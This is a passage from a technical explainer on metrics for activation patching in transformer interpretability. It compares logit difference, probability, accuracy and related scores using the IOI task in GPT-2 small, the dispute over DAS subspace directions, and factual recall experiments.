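To reach the negative cut-off of −0.027, a head has to lower the average probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to 0.003, a tenfold reduction. A head can reach the positive cut-off of 0.033 by raising the probability from 0.03 to 0.063, which is roughly double. Head 11.10 removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability of "Mary" and still missed the negative cut-off. Head 10.7 passed, so it must have removed almost all of it.

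The cut-off is partly why head 11.10 was missed. A few strongly positive heads probably account for most of the standard deviation, and a floor of −0.03 is only a problem when the standard deviation is of similar size. A researcher who looked at the lowest-scoring heads instead might well have noticed 11.10.

With a stronger corruption, probability can miss negative heads entirely. In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, so that a sentence about John and Mary became one about Alice, Bob and Carol. The corrupted prompt now contained neither "Mary" nor "John", and the average probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. Patching a head could therefore lower it by at most 0.0005, and the probability plot showed no negative heads, not even the two Negative Name Movers. Both remained visible with logit difference, because the logit of "Mary" can fall relative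 to that of "John" however unlikely the two names are. Probability also missed both heads when Zhang and Nanda replaced only the two names in the first clause.

They conclude that probability must fail to detect negative components whenever the corruption brings the probability of the right answer close to zero. This is a problem because experimenters usually want a corruption that does so. Adding Gaussian noise to the repeated name left "Mary" with an average probability of 0.13, which could still fall noticeably, and probability detected both heads. But noise disturbs the mechanism under study, so this result is a poor reason to choose noise as the corruption.

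Log-probability is a better way around the floor because it has no lower bound. On these averages, head 11.10 would have lowered the log-probability of "Mary" by about 1.3 nats, though Zhang and Nanda did not include that metric in their comparison. Noising would also help on this task, because disabling a negative head in the clean run should raise the probability of the right name, which has plenty of room to rise from 48%. If the model already gave the right name a probability of 99%, the ceiling would hide the head's effect as the floor did here, because no patch could add more than one percentage point.

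### Five heads and one threshold

Accuracy is a step function of the logit difference, because the model prefers the right answer only when the difference is above zero. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −2.5 and patching each of five heads adds 1. Patching all five restores the clean value of +2.5, but the prediction changes as soon as three are patched.

Patching one head at a time raises the logit difference only to −1.5, so the prediction stays wrong and all five heads get an accuracy effect of 0. Noising also gives an effect of 0, because removing any one head from the clean run leaves the logit difference at +1.5 and the prediction is still right. Accuracy therefore misses all five heads in both directions, although together they account for the entire behaviour.

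Now suppose the experimenter leaves each head patched while patching the next. The table shows what each head adds, again with two tokens.

| Head added | Logit difference after | Gain in logit difference | Gain in log-probability | Gain in probability | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 10.7 points | 0 |
| 2nd | −0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 19.5 points | 0 |
| 3rd | +0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 24.5 points | 1 |
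| 4th | +1.5 | 1 | 0.27 | 19.5 points | 0 |
| 5th | +2.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 10.7 points | 0 |

When measured by accuracy, the third head accounts for the whole effect, but a different head would if the experimenter patched them in a different order. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a discrete score can make real contributors look unimportant because none crosses the threshold alone, and can make one contributor look like the only one that matters because it happened to be the last one needed.

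Averaging over many prompts smooths out the step, but a moderate head's effect on accuracy still depends largely on how many prompts start close to a tie. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference changes the prediction only on prompts that start between −1 and 0. If a quarter of the corrupted runs start there, accuracy rises by 25 percentage points. If they all start around −3.55, the average in the TransformerLens sweep over IOI prompts, the head's effect on accuracy is near zero.

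Rank has many thresholds instead of one, and they are unevenly spaced. Far down the list, thousands of tokens may have nearly the same logit, so a small increase in the answer's logit can move it past hundreds of them. Near the top, the gaps are wider. In the bottle-of-milk prompt, "Mary" leads "John" by 2.74 logits with only one token in between, so a patch could add 2 to the logit of "John" and still leave it 0.74 below "Mary". Rank therefore tends to exaggerate changes among unlikely tokens and miss changes among the likely ones that decide the output.

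### Does a 4% flip rate mean there is nothing there?

A dispute over one direction in GPT-2 small turned partly on this difference between graded and all-or-nothing scores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for the place where the model represents whether the indirect object comes first or second in an IOI sentence. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, they replaced only its projection onto one direction $v$, a vector of length 1:

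$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Some of these directions come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains $v$ by gradient descent until the patch has the intended effect on the output.

The prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names in the first clause, as in "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer to both is "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads signal to the Name Movers which position to avoid, and the signal from one prompt is wrong for the other. If a patch transfers only the position, the Name Movers should attend to the wrong name and the model should answer "John".

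Because the clean and source prompts have the same answer, their logit differences are about equal, and the usual normalised effect would divide by roughly zero. Makelov and colleagues instead divide by the original logit difference, which gives the fractional logit difference decrease:

$$\mathrm{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}}}$$

It is 0% if the patch changes nothing, 100% if the patch leaves the two names equally likely, and above 100% if the patch makes the wrong name more likely than the correct one. They also report interchange accuracy, the fraction of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name. The MLP rows below are for patches to the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP at the last token, and the other rows are for patches to the residual stream at the end of that layer.

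| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that cannot affect the output | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

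The two scores rank the patches almost identically but give very different pictures of the DAS direction in the MLP. Patching it has almost no effect as measured by interchange accuracy, but removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name as measured by FLDD. The logit difference on these prompts averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Cutting the logit difference by 46.7% leaves the right name only about 6.5 times as likely.

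Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD for the reason the five-head example illustrates. Several components in a circuit often contribute to the same signal, so a component that accounts for half of the shift matters even if patching it alone never changes the prediction. They argue that patching three such components together would change it robustly, and their table supports this. If the effects added up, three patches with an FLDD of 46.7% each would reach about 140%. Patching the residual-stream direction, which had an FLDD of 140.7%, changed the prediction 74.8% of the time.

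In the last row, the FLDD is 111.5%, yet the model predicted the wrong name in fewer than half of the cases, so an FLDD above 100% doesn't mean that the model usually predicts the wrong name. A minority of prompts with very large effects can pull the average above 100%. A third token may also sometimes have had a higher logit than both names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend accuracy in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their tradition, researchers propose a simple algorithm for the network's behaviour and check whether interventions on the network have the outcomes the algorithm predicts. The share of matching outcomes is the interchange accuracy. At 100%, the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions tested, which no percentage of a logit difference can guarantee. They had obtained around 85% in earlier work on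 the language model Alpaca, and GPT-2 small gets 91.6% on the IOI task, so they interpret an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

They also give an example in which FLDD misleads. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025. If there are only two possible names, the logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01, an FLDD of 50%, although the model's behaviour has barely changed. This is a good reason to report the unnormalised logit difference alongside the percentage. But the example doesn't describe the IOI results well, because the average logit difference there was 3.5 before patching.

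The experiments in the reply show the opposite weakness. Wu and colleagues trained a DAS direction on the output of each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, although the attention output of the whole layer scored about 48%. When they left out one head at a time, the score dropped most without 8.6 or 8.10, the two S-Inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in that layer. Yet 8.6 alone scored 0%, and the two together scored less than 20%. The result was similar for the name itself in layer 9. Head 9.9, the strongest Name Mover, scored 0% alone, and getting close to the maximum took up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads.

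Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads process this information in a very distributed way. That may be true, but accuracy would also give zero for every head if a few heads each supplied only part of the push needed to change the answer. The TransformerLens sweep, which patched heads one at a time and measured logit difference, identified heads 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9. It patched whole heads between prompts with different answers, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, we can't tell from the zeros alone whether two heads produce most of the effect or all twelve share it.

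A sensitive metric can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an illusion and don't think it shows how the model does the task. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output should have changed nothing, but it reduced the FLDD from 46.7% to 13.5%. In their account, the prompts differ along this disconnected part, and the patch carries the difference into another part that is normally inactive but can influence the output. Patching the whole MLP activation even helped the right answer slightly. A researcher who used only interchange accuracy would have missed this direction, and so would not have been misled by it. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and would treat a well-supported case as a fact about the network's causal structure. Either way, a large logit effect from a trained direction needs more tests before it counts as evidence that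 the model uses that direction.

### When accuracy is the right thing to measure

In confirmatory patching, it is less of a problem that accuracy is all-or-nothing, and this can be an advantage. Heimersheim and Nanda say that accuracy is in some sense the metric we care about, because it measures whether the model gets the question right. The defence by Wu and colleagues is also strongest here. If someone claims that a direction represents the position of a name, it is fair to expect that changing the direction will change the answer. Makelov and colleagues, however, were using their score to decide whether a partial contribution deserved attention, and a threshold is poorly suited to that.

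Accuracy has a ceiling even in confirmatory tests. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared patching along directions trained with DAS to patching the whole activation at the same site. Patching a trained direction often shifts the log-odds of the two answers more than patching the whole activation does, and they argue that most of this excess comes from the training objective rather than the network. They then checked whether the excess would have shown up in accuracy.

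At the last state before the output, the trained direction had an excessive effect in 1,103 combinations of model and task. Patching it gave significantly higher accuracy than patching the whole activation in 555 of them. In 317 of the others, both patches got every test pair right, so their accuracies could not differ. Inside the network, the trained direction's accuracy was significantly higher at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess, and both patches were perfect at only 322. Perfect scores therefore explain more than half of the cases that accuracy missed at the output, but only about 4% of those inside the network. Median accuracies there were 0.33 for the trained direction and 0.16 for the whole activation. Many of the missed differences were probably too small to change whether the answer was correct on enough prompts.

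Some recent papers report both a discrete score and a continuous one. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* records whether a patch ranks the right option first among the four, and the relative change in logits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that state their confidence in words, using ten classes such as "Highly likely" (a probability of 0.8 to 0.9). It reports how often a patch changes the first token of the answer, and the logit of the original class minus the average logit of the other nine.

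The confidence classes are ordered, which creates a problem that the IOI task doesn't have. A patch that moves the model to the neighbouring class counts as one changed token, as does one that moves it from near certainty to near impossibility. The paper therefore adds a third score, the midpoint of the predicted class's range (0.85 for "Highly likely"). This score distinguishes a small revision from a reversal, but it still changes only when the predicted class does.

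## Why is logit difference usually recommended, and when does it mislead?

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for locating behaviour in language models and advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, but when the scores disagree, they trust logit difference most. Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the two recommendations are not independent. But readers can check the argument, because it rests on how a transformer produces its logits.

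### Why contributions to the logit difference add up

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components compute. The argument for logit difference is simplest for direct effects.

The final residual stream $h$ is a sum of vectors $c_k$, one from the embedding and one from each attention head and MLP layer. The final layer normalisation subtracts the mean of $h$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. The unembedding matrix then takes a dot product with a fixed vector $u_t$ for each token. The subtraction and the learned weights of the layer normalisation are linear, so we can fold them into $u_t$ and a constant $b_t$:

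$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot h}{\sigma} + b_t$$

Subtracting the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's gives

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_k (u_r - u_{r'}) \cdot c_k + (b_r - b_{r'})$$

Each component's direct contribution is therefore the dot product of its output with $d = u_r - u_{r'}$, a direction that depends only on the two answer tokens, divided by $\sigma$. Calculating these contributions is called direct logit attribution. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how LLaMA handles causation and antithesis, uses the same identity with "able" and "unable" as the two answers.

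Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, $\sigma$ is 1, and the constants are 0. If the vector for "Mary" is (1, 0, 1) and the one for "John" is (0, 1, 1), then $d$ is (1, −1, 0).

| Component | Vector it adds | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and early layers | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Copying head A | (2.5, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
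| Copying head B | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Negative head | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| All-names head | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last MLP layer | (−0.5, −1, 0) | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Total | (3, 0, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The totals match the clean run of the four-token example. Removing head B lowers the logit difference by 1.5 whether or not head A is still there, so partial contributions are measured at their full size. The negative head's contribution appears as a negative number, and logit difference has no lower bound that could hide it. This is why patching with logit difference detected head 11.10 when patching with probability did not.

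The all-names head gets a score of 0 because its vector is at right angles to $d$. Without it, the logits of "Mary" and "John" would be 3 and 0, and the probability of "Mary" would fall from 0.83 to 0.68, because "the" and "it" would keep their logits. Probability would make this head look important for the IOI task, although it doesn't favor either name. This is Zhang and Nanda's main argument for logit difference. They add that if a patch leaves such a head unaffected, the head won't show up on any metric. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, an all-names head probably has much the same output in both runs, so controlling for it matters more when the corruption adds noise or removes the names.

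Heimersheim and Nanda also call logit difference a more natural unit for transformers. They imagine a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of the other components, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A head can't easily add 20 percentage points to the probability, or multiply the logit difference by 1.5, without information about the rest of the model's output. They concede that the argument fails for components that respond to the current logit difference.

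In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that a fixed bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the typical logit difference of 3. The bias is the same in every run, so it cancels when a patching effect is calculated as the difference between runs, but it distorts the logit difference of a single unpatched prompt.

### Where the sum breaks down

The layer normalisation scale $\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream, so removing one component rescales what all the others contribute. Direct logit attribution leaves out this rescaling because it keeps the scale from the original run. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the resulting error by comparing attribution with the true direct effect, computed by subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream and rerunning the layer normalisation. Over 1,000 text sequences in GPT-2 small, the average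 error was 49% of the average true effect. In a version of the model retrained to work without layer normalisation, the error was 0%.

That experiment scored the logit of the correct next token, and the error is probably smaller for a logit difference. In the bottle-of-milk example, the logit of "Mary" was 18.09, which was 2.74 higher than that of "John". Ignoring the constants, a 1% change in scale moves the logit of "Mary" by 0.18 but the difference by only 0.03. In the greater-than study, Hanna and colleagues checked their attributions against path patching, which lets a patch reach only one chosen part of the model. The results differed in magnitude but were otherwise much the same.

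Rescaling can also hide part of a head's effect. If removing a head makes the residual stream smaller, layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough, because the raw ratios were often extreme and the paper clipped them to the range 0–100%.

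Indirect effects are a bigger exception. The S-Inhibition heads influence the answer mainly by redirecting the Name Movers' attention, so direct attribution gives them low scores even though they can reverse the model's preference. Patching captures this influence because it recomputes everything after the patch. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* measures a component's direct effect by swapping its output just before the final normalisation, then subtracts this from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

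Effects that pass through later layers may not add up, even when measured in logits. One reason is that other heads can take over from a damaged one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups restore about 70% of the lost logits, which would leave only 30% of the original head's contribution visible. They also describe a component that works only if two earlier ones, A and B, are both intact. Denoising A or B alone recovers nothing, so even a continuous metric shows no partial effect, while noising either one destroys the behaviour. The individual effects therefore sum to zero when denoising and to twice the joint effect when noising.

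A head's direct contribution to the output is sometimes more useful than its patching effect. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models with up to 8 billion parameters, looking for the heads that resolve contradictions between worked examples in a prompt. Patching clean activations into a head that detects the contradiction removes the contradiction, so that head looks as if it resolved it. The paper therefore uses direct attribution instead of patching to find the heads that resolve it.

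### Half marks for a broken model

Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that every token gets the same logit. In the four-token example, the logit difference then rises from −3 to 0. The clean value is 3, so the normalised effect is 0.5, even though the patch restored nothing. Nanda points out that zeroing all the logits would have the same result on IOI prompts.

The table shows the normalised effect of this flattening on five scores. The last column assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in which the extra tokens have negligible probability in the clean and corrupted runs.

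| Score | 4 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability difference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 0.60 | −2.54 |
| KL divergence | 0.67 | −3.32 |

With a vocabulary of four tokens, every score goes up, because a uniform guess gives "Mary" a probability of 25%, much more than the 4% it had in the corrupted run. With 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess gives it only 0.002%, so probability, log-probability and KL divergence all show the damage. The two difference metrics still give half the full score because they only compare "Mary" with "John".

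Less drastic damage can also raise the logit difference. A patch that shrinks all the logits by 20% moves it from −3 to −2.4, a normalised effect of 0.1. Many components that really do contribute have effects of about that size in a sweep, so this is a more realistic worry than a completely flat output.

The size of the false positive depends on how strongly the corrupted run favours the wrong answer. A flat output has a logit difference of 0, so its normalised effect is

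$$\frac{0 - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A flat output recovers 0.5 of the logit difference when the corrupted run prefers the wrong answer as strongly as the clean run prefers the right one, and 0 when the corrupted run has no preference. If the corrupted sentence is about Alice, Bob and Carol, the model will probably have little preference between "John" and "Mary", so a flat output should recover almost nothing. One way to check a surprising result is to repeat the experiment with this kind of corruption.

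A quicker check is to look at the two answers' logits separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. In the bottle-of-milk example, GPT-2 small gives both names logits more than 15 above the vocabulary average. Flattening would bring both down to that average, and such a large drop in the logit of "Mary" would show that the patch had not restored the answer.

Accuracy can have a similar problem when a damaged model's default answer happens to be correct. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) shifted the outputs of a model's early or late layers 20% of the way towards their average over a set of texts, then scored the model's prediction of the token three places ahead. On solutions to maths problems, shifting the late layers' outputs raised accuracy on whitespace tokens from about 2% to between 79% and 95% in the three main models. The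 damaged models predicted a single space at 70% to 91% of all positions, whatever the right answer was.

Early layers seemed to matter more for maths than for encyclopedia text when Li and colleagues pooled all tokens, but the difference changed sign in all three models when they excluded whitespace. They replaced activations with averages rather than patching between two prompts, but a patching experiment that pools different kinds of answer token could mislead in the same way.

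A patch can also push the logit difference all the way to the other answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) counts an intervention as successful if the logit difference takes the sign of the source prompt's answer. It calls a success "pernicious" for claims about the model's own mechanism if the intervention relies on later computation that doesn't occur in ordinary runs with the same output. This reliance can't be observed directly in real models, and looking at both logits won't reveal it. For trained directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison with whole-activation patching gives some warning. They express both effects as multiples of the change in logit difference from replacing the entire input. If the trained direction has a larger effect than the whole-activation patch, that doesn't prove the mechanism is artificial, but it is a reason to look further.

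### Did the right answer rise or the wrong one fall?

Even without damage, a logit difference doesn't show which of its two terms has changed. In the four-token example, raising the "Mary" logit by 2 changes the difference by the same amount as lowering the "John" logit by 2.

| Patch | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Log-probability of "Mary" | Log-probability of "John" |
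|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.04 | −3.19 | −0.19 |
| Raises "Mary" | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.24 | −1.42 | −0.42 |
| Lowers "John" | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.15 | −1.92 | −0.92 |

Copying a name and suppressing one are different mechanisms, and the experimenter usually wants to know which occurred. Log-probabilities distinguish them imperfectly because the softmax denominator links the two names, so "Mary" gains log-probability and "John" loses it in both patched rows. The logits clearly distinguish the two cases if the experimenter first centres them by subtracting the average logit. With a vocabulary of realistic size, changing one logit barely affects that average, so centring adds almost no error.

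A drop in the wrong answer's logit is not suspicious in itself, because the same ordinary mechanism can lower it and raise the right answer's logit. For example, when a Name Mover's output on the clean prompt replaces its output on a prompt with the names swapped, the head copies "Mary" instead of "John".

*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) distinguishes boosting one answer from suppressing the other in whole layers, using both the right answer's log-probability and its advantage over the wrong answer. The layers it examined mostly boosted one answer, and it reports none that worked mainly by suppressing the other. This can't be assumed to hold for individual heads, since GPT-2 small has heads that suppress names.

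The logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one reflects any drop in that wrong answer's logit. The persona paper warns that "simple logit difference" misses components that lower the wrong options, but this applies to a metric that uses only the right answer's logit.

### Tokens outside the pair

A patch can improve the logit difference between two names while making the model almost certain to output something else, as in the earlier example with "the". The simplest check is to record the top token over the whole vocabulary. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers, reports how often a patch changes the next token to the expected one, along with a normalised logit difference. Scoring the entire generated number gave very similar results.

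A different remedy is to replace the fixed wrong answer with the strongest rival. Li and colleagues use this as a second measure, the target margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the largest other logit. It turns negative as soon as any token overtakes the right answer, but it is less smooth. Suppose "Mary" stays at 1 and "the" at 2 while a series of patches lowers "John" from 4 to 0:

| Logit of "John" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
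|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target margin | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Once "John" falls below "the", changes in the score for "John" no longer affect the margin. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) tries to predict how interventions change the output of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. It avoids such kinks in the margin by using the same wrong token for every intervention, the one that scores highest in the clean run. This margin doesn't show whether a different wrong token has overtaken that one, so the top token still needs checking.

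*Beyond Patching* (2026) warns that logits can mislead when neighbouring tokens absorb a disproportionate share of the probability, and for such tasks it also reports the probability difference between the two answers. This difference responds to other tokens, but it can move in the wrong direction. If a patch makes "the" nearly certain, both names' probabilities fall close to 0, and so does their difference. In the four-token example, the difference rises from −0.79 to about 0, which counts as half of full recovery. Reporting the two probabilities separately is more informative.

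### Choosing the wrong answer to compare with

Logit difference requires a wrong answer to compare against, and Gaussian noise does not supply one. To compare noise with token replacement, Zhang and Nanda took the wrong answer from the matching token-replacement prompt. This makes the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" well defined, but adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" doesn't specifically push the model towards "Rome". If the model predicts something else, the score may miss it.

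The obvious wrong answer is not always the best one. Nanda imagines a corrupted run in which "Rome" has a logit of 100 and every other token has 0. If a patch does nothing except lower "Rome" to 0, three scores for "Paris" give different results, here with 50,000 tokens:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" | −100 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −100 | −10.8 |
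| Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Berlin" | 0 | 0 |

Only the comparison with "Berlin" shows that the patch added no information about Paris. Nanda suggests that this kind of logit difference may be the most principled choice for factual recall. It also removes the false positive from flattening, because the logits for "Paris" and "Berlin" are about equal in the corrupted run. But it won't detect a component that only suppresses "Rome". A patch that raises the "Paris" logit relative to both "Rome" and "Berlin" probably carries information about Paris. If "Paris" gains only on "Rome", the patch has mainly weakened the corrupted answer.

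The wrong answer used in the logit difference also has to fit what the patch transfers. Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers, and patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10. When the patch worked, the model answered 3, not 60, because the activations carried the position of the larger number and the model gave the number at that position in its current prompt. They therefore scored the smaller number in the corrupted prompt (3) against the larger one (10). Comparing 60 with 10 would have left out the answer that a successful patch produces.

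In open-ended tasks, the experimenter has to find a meaningful pair of tokens to compare. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies when a model begins a citation, and compares the token "[" with the full stop that would end the sentence. It keeps only prompts that follow one template and give clear, opposite top tokens in the clean and corrupted runs. This gives a clean measurement, but the results may not carry over to sentences that the model could reasonably continue in several ways.

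The rule in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* needs less judgment because it takes the rival from the clean run. It also works on questions that the model gets wrong, where the strongest rival is the model's own answer and the logit difference starts below zero.

#### Sets of answers

Any singular verb can follow a singular subject, so a subject–verb agreement prompt has many right answers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes two ways to score this task. One takes the difference in probability between singular and plural verbs, as in the greater-than task, and the other uses summed logits instead of probabilities.

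The difference between summed logits can hide a real preference. Suppose three singular verbs have logits of 5, 4 and 0 and three plural verbs have logits of 4, 4 and 1. Both sets sum to 9, so the difference is zero, yet the singular set is 1.8 times as likely because the most likely verbs account for most of the probability. If the sets differ in size, the difference can also change when the probabilities don't. With three singular and two plural verbs, adding 1 to every logit raises the difference by 1.

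Averaging the logits in each set, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* does, fixes the second problem but not the first. The average logit of a set is still a dot product with one fixed vector, so direct contributions still add up. Scores that sum probabilities, or the exponentials of logits, weight likely answers properly, but direct contributions to them no longer add up.

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) sums the probabilities of a set of continuations for each reading of an idiom. It reports the change in each sum separately, which distinguishes a patch that strengthens the figurative reading from one that only weakens the literal reading.

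#### Answers of several tokens

A single logit difference can't compare 45 with 47 if each digit is its own token, because both answers begin with "4". Hindupur and colleagues avoid this by using only pairs of numbers with different first digits, which they put at about 90% of possible pairs. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches models that read values from bar charts, instead scores the whole answer. It feeds the model each answer $a$ token by token and adds up the log-probabilities:

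$$S(a) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid \text{input}, a_{<t})$$

The score is then $S$ for the original answer minus $S$ for the alternative. Opening tokens that the answers share cancel out. At the first token where they differ, the softmax denominators also cancel, leaving an ordinary logit difference. After that, the model predicts from two different texts, so the denominators no longer cancel and the logits of other tokens affect the score.

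*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses KL divergence for answers of several tokens, and so needs no wrong answer at all.

### Heimersheim and Nanda's table of properties

Heimersheim and Nanda sum up their view of the metrics in a table, where a "yes" is good in the first three columns and bad in the last.

| Score | Continuous | Tracks confidence linearly | Compares John and Mary independently of whether a name comes next | False positive when a patch breaks the model |
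|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit | Yes | Yes (typically) | Yes | Maybe |
| Log-probability | Yes | Not close to $p = 1$ | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Binary metrics | No | No | No | No |

Several entries need qualifying. The "yes" for a single logit in the third column is doubtful because the all-names head in the worked example raises the logit of "Mary" by 1.

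The "no" entries in the last column are also too strong. Probability avoids the false positive only when measured for a single answer, since a difference between two probabilities has the same flaw as logit difference. Log-probability rises under flattening if the right answer started out less likely than a random token, as "Paris" did in Nanda's example. This should be rare in practice. Even with all the names replaced, "Mary" still had an average probability of 0.0005, about 25 times what a uniform guess would give it. Damage can also raise accuracy, as the whitespace results show.

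The table doesn't cover KL divergence or the scoring of complete circuits. Conmy and colleagues object to logit difference for scoring circuits because a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's.

Logit difference is still worth recommending for exploratory patching despite these problems, because most of them are easy to detect. The experimenter can save both logits, the right answer's log-probability and the top token from the same patched run with almost no extra computation. A badly chosen wrong answer is harder to detect, since several scores based on the same poor comparison may agree.

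There is less evidence from larger models. Zhang and Nanda tested models with up to 6 billion parameters. Hindupur and colleagues used logit difference on a model with 7 billion, but they didn't repeat the comparison of metrics. Direct contributions add up because of the architecture, so this should hold at any size in models that turn the residual stream into logits in the same way. But in a model with more layers, each component has more opportunities to act through later ones, and the argument from additivity is weaker for those indirect effects.

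## In which experiments did changing the metric change the finding?

The clearest case is factual recall, where switching from probability to logit difference can change which token position looks most important. Searches for attention heads have mostly found the same strongest heads whichever metric was used, but different weaker and negative ones. Most of this evidence comes from Zhang and Nanda, who reran several published experiments with different metrics and corruptions.

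### Which subject token matters most?

Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, and located factual recall in GPT-2 XL in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The choice of metric mainly affects the finding about token position rather than the one about layers.

Zhang and Nanda tested it on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and for token replacement, each was the corrupted version of the other. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49%, with an average logit difference of 6.85. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in windows of five adjacent layers at every token position. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token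 by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last subject token had the larger total effect. With noise, the last token has the larger effect on probability, but the middle tokens have the larger effect on logit difference. With token replacement, the last token's effect is larger on both metrics, more than four times as large for probability but only 22% larger for logit difference. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency with windows of three and ten layers, and in their plots for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

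So if Meng and colleagues had used logit difference, they might not have singled out the last subject token. The claim that this token matters most depends on the metric, but the token matters on either one, since even at a ratio of 0.77 its effect is about three quarters of the middle tokens' total.

The ratios are weak evidence about the middle layers because they add up the effects of all layers, including the first few, where patching has large effects in GPT-2 on any task. The part of the claim about layers depends more on the corruption and on how many layers the experimenter patches together than on the metric. When Zhang and Nanda patched one MLP layer at a time at the last subject token, they found a weak peak in the middle layers or none, whichever metric and corruption they used.

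One likely reason the ratios differ is that probability gives more weight to an effect concentrated in one window than to the same effect spread over several. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −5 and there are only two possible answers. At the last subject token, one window raises the logit difference by 4. At a middle token, four windows raise it by 1 each. The totals are equal in logits, so the ratio is 1. In probability, the single strong window adds 26.2 percentage points and the four weaker ones add 4.5 in total, so the ratio is 5.8.

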